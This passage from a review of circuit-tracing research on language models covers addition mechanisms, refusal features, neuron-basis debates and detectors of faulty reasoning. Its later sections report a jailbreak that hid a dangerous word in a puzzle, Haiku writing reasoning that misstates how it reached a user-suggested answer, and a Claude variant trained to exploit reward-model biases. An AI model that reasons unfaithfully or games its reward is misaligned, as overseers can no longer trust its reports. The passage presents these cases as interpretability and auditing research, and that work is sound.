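There may be a second reason. Rotation requires multiplication, since

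$$\cos(x + y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

and a transcoder feature only adds up its inputs. The neurons of Llama 3.1 8B do multiply, because each one takes the product of two separate readings of the residual stream. A transcoder trained on Llama might therefore need lookup features for a step that the model does by multiplication. This argument probably doesn't apply to Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues describe the neurons in their model as adding up their inputs before a non-linear step, as features do, and present lookup features as a consequence of the design of both the model and the CLT.

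### Tests of addition in Llama 3.1 8B

The most detailed account of addition in an open model comes from Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a study Goodfire took part in. They first located the directions in the residual stream that carry the answer, then looked for MLP neurons that write along them. At layer 18 they found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%.

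The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, each neuron pushes in its own direction on a circle, with a strength that depends on the two inputs, and the pushes add up to point at the sum. Removing the two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even makes the model more likely to give neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

The study also supports Lindsey and colleagues' claim that models reuse their addition machinery. Asked which month comes six months after August, Llama first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues took the activity that carries the answer in month questions and copied it into ordinary sums, the model printed the number they predicted, such as 14, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The neurons that matter for months and weekdays are all among the 28. This reuse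 resembles that of the "6 and 9" feature in the journal citation, though Feucht and colleagues used no transcoders.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski checked how transcoders represent this mechanism. They examined three transcoders for layer 18 of the same model and picked out the features that write strongly along the directions Feucht and colleagues had found for addition. The three sets had 50, 48 and 87 such features, with the same periods as the neurons. Many were close copies of single neurons. Of the 87 features in the largest set, 63 had output directions that closely matched one of the 28 neurons, and their activations across all the sums were also similar, with an average correlation of 0.78. The other 24 matched less well. The table shows how accuracy changed when the researchers subtracted different groups from the MLP's output.

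| Contributions removed at layer 18 | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 features that closely match neurons | 75.2% |
| The 24 other features | No noticeable change |

So a transcoder can contain nearly the whole mechanism, including its periods. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 looser features as artefacts of incomplete training because removing them alone has no effect. Their own figures make this doubtful, since removing the 63 close matches causes a drop of 19 percentage points, while removing all 87 features causes a drop of 64. The 24 looser features therefore matter a great deal once the close matches are gone, and they may act as a backup.

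The lookup-table and rotation accounts can be partly reconciled. A neuron with a period of 10 that responds to 6, 16, 26 and so on looks much like a lookup feature for "ends in 6" on a plot of all sums. The same neuron can look like a table entry on its own and like part of a rotation when its output direction is compared with those of its neighbours. Only Anthropic can check whether Haiku's lookup features also fit together this way, by testing whether their output directions form a circle in the order of the last digit.

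The experiment is a limited test of circuit tracing because it used transcoders for a single layer and no attribution graph, and the researchers knew in advance where to look. It doesn't show that someone who traced 36 + 59 through Llama would have discovered the periods. It also isn't independent of Anthropic, since Piotrowski works there and Shabalin was in its fellowship programme. Meta's transcoders for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B cover the whole model, so an outsider could now trace the sum, look for the separate paths and repeat the steering experiments.

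Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar relationship between features and geometry in another task involving numbers. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that Haiku tracks its position in a line of text using features that each respond around a particular character position and together cover a smooth curve. In Gemma 3 4B, the average activity at each position also forms a smooth spiral in layers 18 to 22. Seven of the eight clearest position features in layer 20 follow the response of a single neuron. The spiral is weaker evidence of how Gemma determines when to break a line, because the directions that carry position have more causal effect in the first few layers than in the layers where it is clearest.

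## What else have outside researchers done with the tools?

Outside researchers have used the tools to study new questions, such as how to spot mistakes in a model's written reasoning and how a model combines an image with text. The August 2025 joint report and the case studies in the library paper did not cover six results from the Haiku study: names the model doesn't recognise, refusals, a jailbreak, unfaithful written reasoning, a hidden goal and medical diagnosis. Later work has studied at least refusals and unfaithful reasoning.

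### Invented facts and known names

When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. Asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". In the Haiku study, Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to "can't answer" features, which are active by default in any conversation with a user until features for familiar people and known answers suppress them. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport.

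The same mechanism may explain some invented facts. Haiku wrongly credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper on image recognition. Several of the known-name features were weakly active on that question, so the name alone may have been enough to weaken the default refusal, even though Haiku lacked the answer. Strongly inhibiting those features eventually made it decline.

Some of the tests failed. Activating the "unknown name" features did not stop Haiku from answering the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked needed strengths far above the features' normal values. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

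Ferrando and colleagues, whom the Haiku study cites, had already used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown names in other models, and shown that they affect whether a model treats a question as one it can answer. The Haiku study added the circuit, in which a familiar name suppresses a default refusal. Testing that circuit on an open-weight model requires a chat model, because the default seems to come from fine-tuning. Without the chat format, even Haiku guessed that Batkin played pickleball.

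### Refusals and a jailbreak

Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, but it will write one for either alone. Lindsey and colleagues traced this refusal, then computed graphs for 200 harmful prompts from the public Sorry-Bench collection. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused. Features for particular dangers, such as hacking backdoors, feed into general "harmful request" features, which lead to a refusal. The researchers suspect that a model learns about the dangers from ordinary text and that fine-tuning then connects this knowledge to refusing.

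They observed that dictionaries trained only on ordinary text had very few refusal features, which supports the worry about using base-model transcoders on chat models. An outside researcher who traced a refusal with such a dictionary could wrongly conclude that the model refuses through some other mechanism.

At least one paper has studied refusals since Hanna and colleagues pointed out the lack of systematic circuit studies. *CRaFT* (May 2026), which *Circuit-Diff* cites, uses circuits to select refusal features from cross-layer transcoders.

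A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The one in the Haiku study disguised a dangerous word as a puzzle. Haiku solved the puzzle, began to comply, then refused at the start of the next sentence. In the graph, features supplied the pieces of the word independently, and nothing combined them into the idea of a harmful request. When Lindsey and colleagues activated a feature for the harmful request as soon as the word appeared, Haiku could refuse at once.

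They also tested why the refusal came at the start of a new sentence, by setting the "new sentence" features to zero. Haiku mostly refused directly when attention patterns were frozen, but kept complying when they could change. The effect therefore depends on changes in attention patterns, which the graph leaves out.

### Unfaithful reasoning and hidden goals

Models often write out their reasoning before answering, and the written steps can misrepresent how they reached the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5. Haiku can't calculate that cosine directly. The prompt said the user had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4, and Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. In the graph, features for the suggested 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 led to "say 8".

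The researchers then varied the suggested answer, and Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. When the problem was one Haiku could solve, the square root of 0.64, it gave the right answer regardless of the hint. This control shows that the hint matters when the model can't do the calculation. The graph does not show why Haiku attended to the hint.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen explain that they did not try to repeat this experiment because Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters struggle with such complex tasks. They expect the method to work on more capable open models, because the answer is a single token, which can serve as the starting point for a graph.

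*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in the written reasoning, builds a compact graph for each sentence, and looks for places where the written reasoning doesn't match the internal computation. Lindsey and colleagues had suggested a similar search for signs of unfaithful reasoning that recur across prompts and could be used in an automatic detector. They studied prompts where they already suspected what the model was doing, so detecting unfaithful reasoning in unfamiliar cases is a harder test of the method.

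The hidden-goal result used a version of Claude that other researchers had trained to seek high scores from a reward model, the program that rates responses during training. The training data described biases that this reward model supposedly had, such as giving higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. One feature represented these biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations that Lindsey and colleagues tried, but on only one of the same 100 questions without the chat format. Suppressing a group of such features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

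To repeat this on an open model, someone would have to train a model with a hidden goal and probably new transcoders, since those made for the unmodified model might not fit the new one.

A hidden goal may also affect a whole response without determining any one word, which leaves no obvious output to trace. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting instead from a direction in the model's internal activity that represents an action, such as refusing or making a particular suggestion. Researchers could find the direction with a probe, or by comparing average activity when the model does and doesn't act that way. They say few researchers have tried this.

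### Medical diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues told Haiku about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which one other symptom to check for. It chose visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't name preeclampsia, but features representing it were active and promoted symptoms that would confirm the diagnosis. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku suggested decreased appetite instead, which fits the other diagnosis in the graph, a disorder of the bile system.

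They call this a single, brief case study. In another example, about a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, Haiku's question was about chest pain, and they could not tell from the graph whether the model was comparing two diagnoses.

This is probably the easiest of the six results to test on an open model. It doesn't involve a hidden goal or a refusal, and the answer starts with an informative word. An experimenter would first have to check that the model knows enough medicine to answer well, which may rule out models the size of Gemma 2 2B. Hanna and Ameisen wrote that circuit studies of open models above 8 billion parameters were still rare, and that a lack of open transcoders held back work on large models. The PLTs for Gemma 3 27B partly remove that obstacle.

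### Clause boundaries in Llama 3.2 1B

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2025), Hanna and Mueller studied how language models handle sentence fragments that can continue in two ways. In "Because the suspect changed the file", for example, "the file" may be what the suspect changed, as in "Because the suspect changed the file, he was arrested". It may also be the subject of the next clause, as in "Because the suspect changed the file was discarded", which would be clearer with a comma after "changed".

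According to the joint report by Lindsey and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B has features that track where a clause ends, and changing them changes how the model continues the fragment. Transcoder graphs also showed features for tokens that end a clause and tokens that are a sentence's subject. The report's summary gives no figures for how often the interventions worked.

Hanna and Mueller had already described the mechanism, so the graphs served mainly as a check on the method. The check was not independent of Anthropic, where Hanna had a fellowship. The graphs also made the work easier. According to Hanna and colleagues, *circuit-tracer* needs only one prompt, while earlier tools for finding feature circuits required the researcher to build a dataset and choose a measure of the model's behaviour.

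### Detecting faulty reasoning steps

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough numerical test of the tools on a practical task. The five researchers, from Meta and the University of Edinburgh, tested whether they could use the graph of a written reasoning step to detect that the step is wrong. They computed the graphs with *circuit-tracer* and Meta's transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

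The model solved three kinds of problem step by step: true-or-false logical expressions, arithmetic expressions, and word problems from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics questions. A program checked the steps for the first two kinds. For GSM8K, the larger Llama 3.3 70B Instruct judged each step, and the researchers reviewed many of its judgements by hand.

The researchers computed a graph for each step and pruned it to the nodes and edges that held most of the influence. They then summarized each pruned graph as a list of numbers, such as how many features remained, how active they were, which layers they came from and how densely they were connected. They trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong. The numbers don't record what the features mean, so nobody had to label the features in thousands of graphs.

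The comparison included ten simpler methods. Five used only the model's output scores, three tracked how its internal activity changed from layer to layer, and two were probes trained on its average activity during the step. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 50%. The last two columns show how many correct steps a method would flag if it had to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

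| Problems | AUROC, graph classifier | AUROC, best simpler method | False alarms, graph classifier | False alarms, best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79.2% | 88.4% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37.1% | 63.3% |
| GSM8K word problems | 70.2% | 62.6% | 79.6% | 86.3% |

The graph classifier did better than every simpler method on all three kinds of problem. Its lead was wide on arithmetic and held up as the expressions grew from five to ten operators. But on the word problems, the closest of the three to ordinary use, it would have to flag about four in five correct steps to catch nearly all the errors. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the graphs' statistics in two dimensions, the wrong steps formed a dense cluster inside the wider spread of correct ones, which helps explain the false alarms.

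Part of the advantage may come from training. The classifier learned from labelled steps like those in the test, while most of the simpler methods used no labels. When Zhao and colleagues trained it on arithmetic and tested it on GSM8K, its AUROC fell to 57.0%, below the 62.6% of a method that uses only the output scores. Trained on logical expressions, it scored 44.4% on GSM8K, worse than guessing. Training on all three kinds of task together restored its GSM8K score to 70.6%. The classifier learns what errors look like in the tasks it has seen, and the study found no sign of faulty reasoning that holds across tasks.

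The two probes did use labels, and a fair test of whether tracing is worthwhile depends heavily on comparing it with them. They scored only 53% to 56%, barely better than guessing, which is surprisingly weak given that probes can often read information from a model's activity. Zhao and colleagues also tried a probe on the last token of each step, which did slightly worse.

It is also unclear how much of the signal depends on the connections in the graph. Zhao and colleagues removed one group of numbers at a time and retrained the classifier on arithmetic:

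| Numbers removed | AUROC on arithmetic |
|---|---|
| None | 92.5% |
| Activation and influence of the features | 88.3% |
| Overall counts, and the probability and entropy of the output | 89.6% |
| Pattern of connections | 90.9% |

The pattern of connections mattered least, which is a little discouraging for tools that analyse the connections alone, such as Circuit-Motifs. Michael J. Kenney built it to look for small recurring patterns in attribution graphs, and Lin and colleagues describe it in their April 2026 update. The influence figures also require a graph, but the activations do not. None of the ten simpler methods used transcoder activations without a graph. Testing that would show whether the compute-heavy tracing step is necessary.

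Zhao and colleagues also used their graphs to correct two errors. In one, Llama had to evaluate (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)). It wrote 5 + 9 = 14, then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7 first. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers used the graph to find a highly active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected the other error by amplifying a feature that was too weak.

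Researchers could not have found these repairs from a probe's score, because a score doesn't identify a feature to change. The explanation is shallow, though, because it doesn't show why the feature became active too early. A last-layer feature acts almost directly on the output, so suppressing it may do little more than stop the model from writing a multiplication, and the only other operation in this expression was the correct one. Zhao and colleagues also say that they analysed the replacement model, so the repair is indirect evidence about the original Llama. They call it a proof of concept and think the whole method needs too much computation for checking reasoning in practice.

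*CodeCircuit* (2026) applies a similar idea to computer programs. It computes *circuit-tracer* graphs for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and pairs them with labels that record whether the generated code was correct. To keep the graphs manageable, the pipeline keeps at most 8,192 features per graph and skips prompts longer than 550 characters, so it covers only short pieces of code. Meta's classifier transferred badly between tasks, so the most useful test of such a detector would be on kinds of programs it wasn't trained on.

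### Circuits that start from an image

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, Jingcheng Yang, Tianhu Xiong and three colleagues extended *circuit-tracer* to Gemma 3 4B, a chat model that accepts both images and text. Four of the five were at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and the fifth, a Meta employee, worked on the project independently.

Gemma turns each image into 256 tokens that enter the language model alongside the text. Yang and colleagues trained a PLT for each of the model's 34 layers on a mixture of text, captioned photographs and questions about images. The PLTs have about 5.6 million features in total, and training them took about 60 hours on eight H100s. Transcoders trained on the mixture explained more of the MLP output at every layer than transcoders trained on text alone. Each set was tested on the kind of data it was trained on, so the comparison doesn't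 show how well the text-only set would work on images.

Labelling the features took more effort than tracing. Image tokens have no readable content, unlike the passages that activate a text feature, so Yang and colleagues calculated which parts of the picture each token drew on and displayed them as heat maps. Computing one graph took 20 minutes on an H100, while collecting examples for its roughly 1,000 features took about 20 hours. For a picture of a sea otter, they added 30 more otter photographs to make the features easier to interpret.

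They report four main findings:

- Features that respond to a concept both in pictures and in text appear only from about layer 20. Earlier layers mostly keep the two apart.
- Given a picture of "1+2", the model has visual features for "3" in its middle layers, so it may do part of the sum in visual form.
- A picture of Mars activates features for space shuttles, although the prompt doesn't mention them.
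- When a picture shows a hand with six fingers, the model says five. Features for "hand" strongly promote "five" and drown out the features that could count the fingers.

The most direct test used the prompt "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars. Yang and colleagues suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated the Earth features they had found with a picture of Earth. The later features and the output both changed to concepts related to Earth. This test closely resembles the swap of Texas for California in Gemma 2 2B and has the same weakness, but it shows that this kind of intervention also works when the information comes from a picture.

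The evidence for the sum is weaker. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they find it hard to tell features that carry out a calculation from features that represent its result, so the visual "3" may appear after the model has worked out the answer. One test would be to suppress the feature and check whether the model still answers 3. Their account of the six-fingered hand has a similar gap. In the graph, "hand" features seem to compete with counting features, which could be tested by suppressing the "hand" features and checking whether the model then counts six fingers.

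Yang and colleagues ran all their interventions on the replacement model, not the original Gemma. The library's limit of 7,500 feature nodes also matters more for images than for text, because the image tokens alone produce about 418,000 active features (48 per token in each of 34 layers). Many of the visual features in the graphs were near-duplicates, which they attribute partly to using PLTs.

The study doesn't compare the graphs with a simpler method. Copying the model's whole internal activity from the picture of Earth into the run with Mars would probably also have changed the answer, without any transcoders. The graphs did suggest specific hypotheses, such as the link between Mars and space shuttles, that a researcher might not have thought to test. Yang and colleagues say that the human effort needed to find each circuit makes quantitative evaluation difficult, and they examined only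 one model.

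## What do the graphs leave out, and do the proposed fixes work?

Circuits in image models were hard to evaluate because each one took so much human effort. Circuits in language models have the same problem, since someone has to label and group the features of every graph. Users of the open tools also run into three gaps in the graphs: the method freezes attention, error nodes can hide the circuit, and each graph covers a single prompt. Researchers have proposed fixes for all four problems, but the evidence that they work is very uneven.

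### Why a head attends where it does

A graph shows what attention heads carried from "Dallas" to a later token. Because the method freezes attention, the graph can't show why the heads attended to "Dallas".

Researchers have worked around this by hand. Hanna and Ameisen, for example, needed a separate experiment to test what drew Qwen3's attention heads back to the rhyme. Birardi and Paulo built their graphs of US states with frozen attention but let attention change while they steered. They suspect this mismatch caused some of the failed swaps, though they didn't measure how many.

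Tracing the cause of attention is possible in principle because of how a head computes its pattern. For a token at position *t*, the head gives each earlier position *p* a score:

$$s_{t,p} = (W_Q\,x_t)^{\top}(W_K\,x_p)$$

Here $x_t$ and $x_p$ are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's fixed query and key matrices. The model then turns the scores for all positions into weights that add up to 1. If each vector is a sum of features with activations $a_i$ and $b_j$ and output directions $d_i$ and $d_j$, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

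$$s_{t,p} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\,(W_Q d_i)^{\top}(W_K d_j)$$

In an invented example, an attention head at the final "is" gives "Dallas" a score of 6. Most of that score, 4 points, comes from a "place name needed" feature on "is" paired with a "city" feature on "Dallas". Researchers call this kind of analysis QK tracing, after the query and key matrices. Anthropic's researchers introduced their own version of attention tracing in 2025.

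The available version for open models comes from OpenMOSS, which calls its sparse units for attention Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention) features. The Qwen3 1.7B graphs that Lin and colleagues announced show Lorsa features as triangles and transcoder features as circles. Selecting a triangle shows which earlier tokens it drew on, and a side panel lists the pairs of features that contributed most to its attention and the single features that contributed most overall. In the example graph, which traces the Dallas prompt, a user can therefore look up both what moved between two tokens and which features contributed most to the attention between them.

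Lin and colleagues announced these graphs without accuracy figures, and there are reasons to be careful with them. Lorsa features approximate the attention layers, so they add error on top of the transcoders' error. The pairs also explain the score of one position, whereas the final weight depends on how that score compares with all the others. "Dallas" may get the most weight because its own score is high or because the other scores in the sentence are low. A good test would be to suppress the features that a QK trace ranks highest and check whether the head in the original Qwen3 stops attending to "Dallas".

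Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, take a cheaper approach that answers part of the question. They calculate how much an earlier token contributed to a feature through one head:

$$c_{p \to t} = \alpha_{t,p}\; e^{\top} W_{OV}\, x_p$$

where $\alpha_{t,p}$ is the attention weight, $e$ holds the feature's encoder weights and $W_{OV}$ is the matrix the head applies to whatever it copies. They then hide every token that contributed little. This made sense of feature 619 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which was active on passages with no obvious pattern. The remaining tokens showed that it is active on things the text has already mentioned or marks as known, with words such as "the", "this" or "former". The method reveals what attention brought to a feature, but it takes the attention weights as given, like an ordinary graph.

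### Replacing transcoders with the model's own neurons

Error nodes exist because transcoders only approximate the MLPs. In the joint report, Lindsey and colleagues call them "simply too prevalent" in many graphs. Neurons reproduce the MLP's output exactly, so a graph whose nodes are neurons doesn't need error nodes for the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues had already pointed out that neurons could serve as nodes, with some loss of sparsity, completeness or interpretability.

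Arora and colleagues dispute that using neurons instead of features means giving up sparsity. They report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and they use this result to trace circuits end to end through neurons. If this holds generally, a graph over neurons need not be much larger than one over features. However, their main comparison is with sparse autoencoders, and *circuit-tracer* uses transcoders.

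Tracing through neurons instead of transcoders removes the approximation error, but it makes the edge weights depend more on the rule the tracing program uses to assign credit. Llama's neurons multiply two readings of the residual stream, and there is no single correct way to divide credit for a product among its inputs.

An older and more widespread objection is that nobody can read neurons. In October 2026, Goodfire's Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for this. The best-known evidence is a neuron in an early image model that is active on both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers took as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both have. He argues that neurons mostly grow by branching out from one idea. For example, a neuron that began by detecting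 the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

The newsletter thezvi quotes his estimates for Qwen3 32B, which come from a preliminary audit:

| Share of neuron poles | What Cammarata found |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

A pole is one side of a neuron. Neurons in models like Qwen3 can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts the two sides separately.

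Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the joint report, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and some of the examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. For example, a neuron that responds to pointed objects could play a quite different role when it is active together with another neuron.

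The often-repeated jump from 1.7% to 90% is also misleading, as thezvi points out, because the lower figure comes from a 2023 project on GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Cammarata has since examined 500 random neurons from GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% have one main meaning. This comparison uses the same model, but the tools and the standard for "one meaning" changed between the two counts, so it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from neurons being clearer than people thought.

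For circuit tracing, the definition matters more than the exact percentage. An analyst would have little trouble with a neuron for both "diy" and "do it yourself", since the prompt usually makes clear which use is active. A neuron with two unrelated uses would be harder to label, but a graph could still help by showing what activated it on a given prompt.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, tested a narrower claim that bears more directly on graphs. They looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automatic description of when it activates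 doesn't mention "John", so someone who read only that description would misunderstand the neuron's part in either circuit.

They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although the neurons involved mostly represent related concepts. The "Texas" step in a neuron graph would therefore probably be a large group of neurons. An analyst could read it, but would have more nodes to sort than with a CLT that has a few dedicated Texas features.

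The work on addition in Llama 3.1 8B is consistent with these results, as 28 neurons carried most of the mechanism at one layer. Goodfire followed up Cammarata's essay in November with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which describes neurons as "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". Some of the people now trying to do without transcoders have close ties to the method. Three of the paper's five authors had worked on the joint report about transcoders, and Shone did the work with Dunlap in Anthropic's fellowship programme, where Hanna and Piotrowski had built *circuit-tracer*.

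Neurons have a practical advantage for studying fine-tuned models, because a transcoder made for the original model may no longer fit. This is one reason the hidden-goal experiment is hard to repeat. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base version, and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. However, the neurons they chose were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

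The most useful comparison for users would be to trace the same prompts through Gemma 2 2B's neurons and through its CLT, count the nodes each graph needs, and steer the same step in both. Both graphs would still treat attention patterns as fixed, so neither would explain how those patterns form.

### From one prompt to a general mechanism

Lindsey and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes *x* + *y* for any two numbers.

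A graph of a single prompt also leaves out inactive features, including those that other features have suppressed. On a question about Michael Jordan, for example, the known-name features may completely switch off Haiku's default "can't answer" features, which then get no node. Tracing a second prompt, such as the one about the unknown Michael Batkin, reveals the missing features, but the analyst has to know which second prompt to try. Lindsey and colleagues list as open questions how to find such suppressive effects and how to merge graphs from several prompts.

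**Merging.** Golimblevskaia and colleagues do a small version of this, one feature at a time. They sample 100 passages on which a feature is active and record which earlier features, and which combinations of attention head and token distance, contributed to it in each. They drop contributors that occur in too few passages, measure how much the remaining sets overlap, and group the passages with a standard clustering algorithm. Each cluster is a different way of activating the same feature.

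The number of clusters per feature varied with depth in Gemma 2 2B. Features in layer 0 had 1.05 clusters on average, so they nearly always had a single cause. The average was 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. A graph of one prompt shows only one of a feature's possible causes, so in the middle of the model it may be a poor guide to what the feature does on other prompts. The researchers think better settings could merge some clusters, so some may be variants of one circuit.

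**Counting patterns.** Michael J. Kenney's Circuit-Motifs counts small recurring patterns, or motifs, a technique from systems biology, where it is used on networks such as genes that regulate each other. In one three-node motif, A acts on C both directly and through B. The Dallas graph contains this motif because "Dallas" promotes "Austin" directly and through "Texas". Motif counts can be compared across prompts that have no features in common. They reflect the structure of a computation but not its content, so a fact about Texas and a sum could have the same counts. Lin and colleagues describe the tool but give no results from it.

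**Reading the weights.** A transcoder's weights are the same for every prompt, so they are an obvious place to look for general mechanisms. The simplest fixed connection between two PLT features on the same token is $d^{\top}e$, which is the edge formula without the activation and the Jacobian.

Interference makes the weights between features hard to interpret. The transcoders that Golimblevskaia and colleagues used for Gemma 2 2B have about 16,000 features per layer, so any two layers have over 250 million connections between them. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so the features' directions overlap by accident, and most pairs have a non-zero connection even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues tried to remove the accidental connections by averaging the actual contributions features make to one another over a large body of text. The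 averages often differed a lot from the raw weights, so the result depends on the choice of text, which is one of the things an analysis of weights was supposed to avoid.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues keep only the extreme connections instead. Their procedure, WeightLens, works through the layers from first to last:

1. It compares a feature's encoder weights with every token in the vocabulary and keeps the tokens that stand out, at more than 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the average, depending on the model.
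2. It finds the earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one (more than 3 standard deviations) and adds the tokens that describe them to the list.
3. It runs the tokens through the model and discards any that don't activate the feature.

The last step guards against interference, since an accidental connection is unlikely to activate the feature in practice. But it also discards features that need context. WeightLens produced a description that passed the check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma and Llama the share was lowest in the middle layers, and Gemma's layer 12 had hardly any. The six Texas features in the hand-labelled Dallas graph come from layers 4 to 20, so weights alone least often yield a valid description around the layers where a circuit's intermediate steps tend to be.

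Descriptions that passed the check were about as good as those from the usual method, which shows a second language model the passages that activate each feature most. WeightLens is useful because it needs neither the passages nor the second model. But it only labels individual features and doesn't produce a circuit, and interference is still a problem for anyone who wants to read the connections between features as a general algorithm.

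**Training sparse models.** One could also avoid the problem by training a model whose weights are mostly zero, which leaves far fewer connections to explain. OpenAI trained such a model on Python code, and Neuronpedia has a viewer for its MLPs, which Lin and colleagues warn nobody has fully validated. Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim are studying random non-zero weights one at a time. They set a weight to zero, see which text this affects, and aim to write a short program that predicts when the weight matters. This is a much stricter standard of understanding than a label on a graph, but the model was built for this purpose, and the work doesn't help anyone understand Gemma or Llama.

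### Automatic labels and how to score them

Birardi and Paulo cite a figure of about two hours for an experienced person to read one graph. Their pipeline takes 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on a single modest GPU, from computing the graph to producing the finished groups.

The labeling rules depend on the extra prompts. Feature 74108 of the CLT for Gemma 2 2B has an activation of only 3.6 on "is" in the Dallas prompt, which on its own would suggest a feature for "is". Across five short probe prompts, it was also active on "the" and "as", and it reached about 63 on "the" directly before "capital". The rules therefore label it "Say (capital)", a feature that promotes the next word.

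The rules sort features into four roles. Some features are consistently active on the same word, some on a family of related words, some diffusely over the whole prompt, and some on function words just before the word they promote. To count as a detector of one word, for example, a feature must have the same peak word in at least 80% of the probes. The rules leave ungrouped any feature that fits no role or changes role too often between probes. Anyone who disagrees with a label can look up the threshold that produced it, which isn't possible with a label from a language model or a human analyst.

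Birardi and Paulo compared their groups for the Dallas prompt with a published set that people had made by hand:

| Grouping of the Dallas graph | Features grouped | Supernodes | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| By hand | About 20 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The automatic grouping scores higher, but it includes over twenty times as many features. Only grouped features count toward these scores, so a larger selection would probably score higher whatever its labels. The 0.30 that people captured with so few features is more impressive.

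Steering is a better test because it depends on the labels, and the two groupings performed almost equally on it, at 40 and 38 states out of 49. The hand-made labels covered only the Texas side of each swap because nobody had labelled the other states' graphs, so the comparison doesn't show how well people would have done on those.

The two groupings differed greatly in size but passed the same test almost equally well, so a successful steering experiment can't show that an analyst has found the only valid circuit. It shows that the groups contain enough of the right features to control the answer. Two analysts could draw noticeably different circuits from the same graph, and both could steer the answer successfully.

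The choice of score matters just as much. In three of Birardi and Paulo's four kinds of question, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, so scoring labels by whether the old answer disappears would have favored the random features. Birardi and Paulo also cite work by Thomas Heap and colleagues, who found that automatic scores for how well a label fits a feature can be similar for trained models and for models with random weights. A good score of that kind shows that someone can describe a feature, but not that the model uses it.

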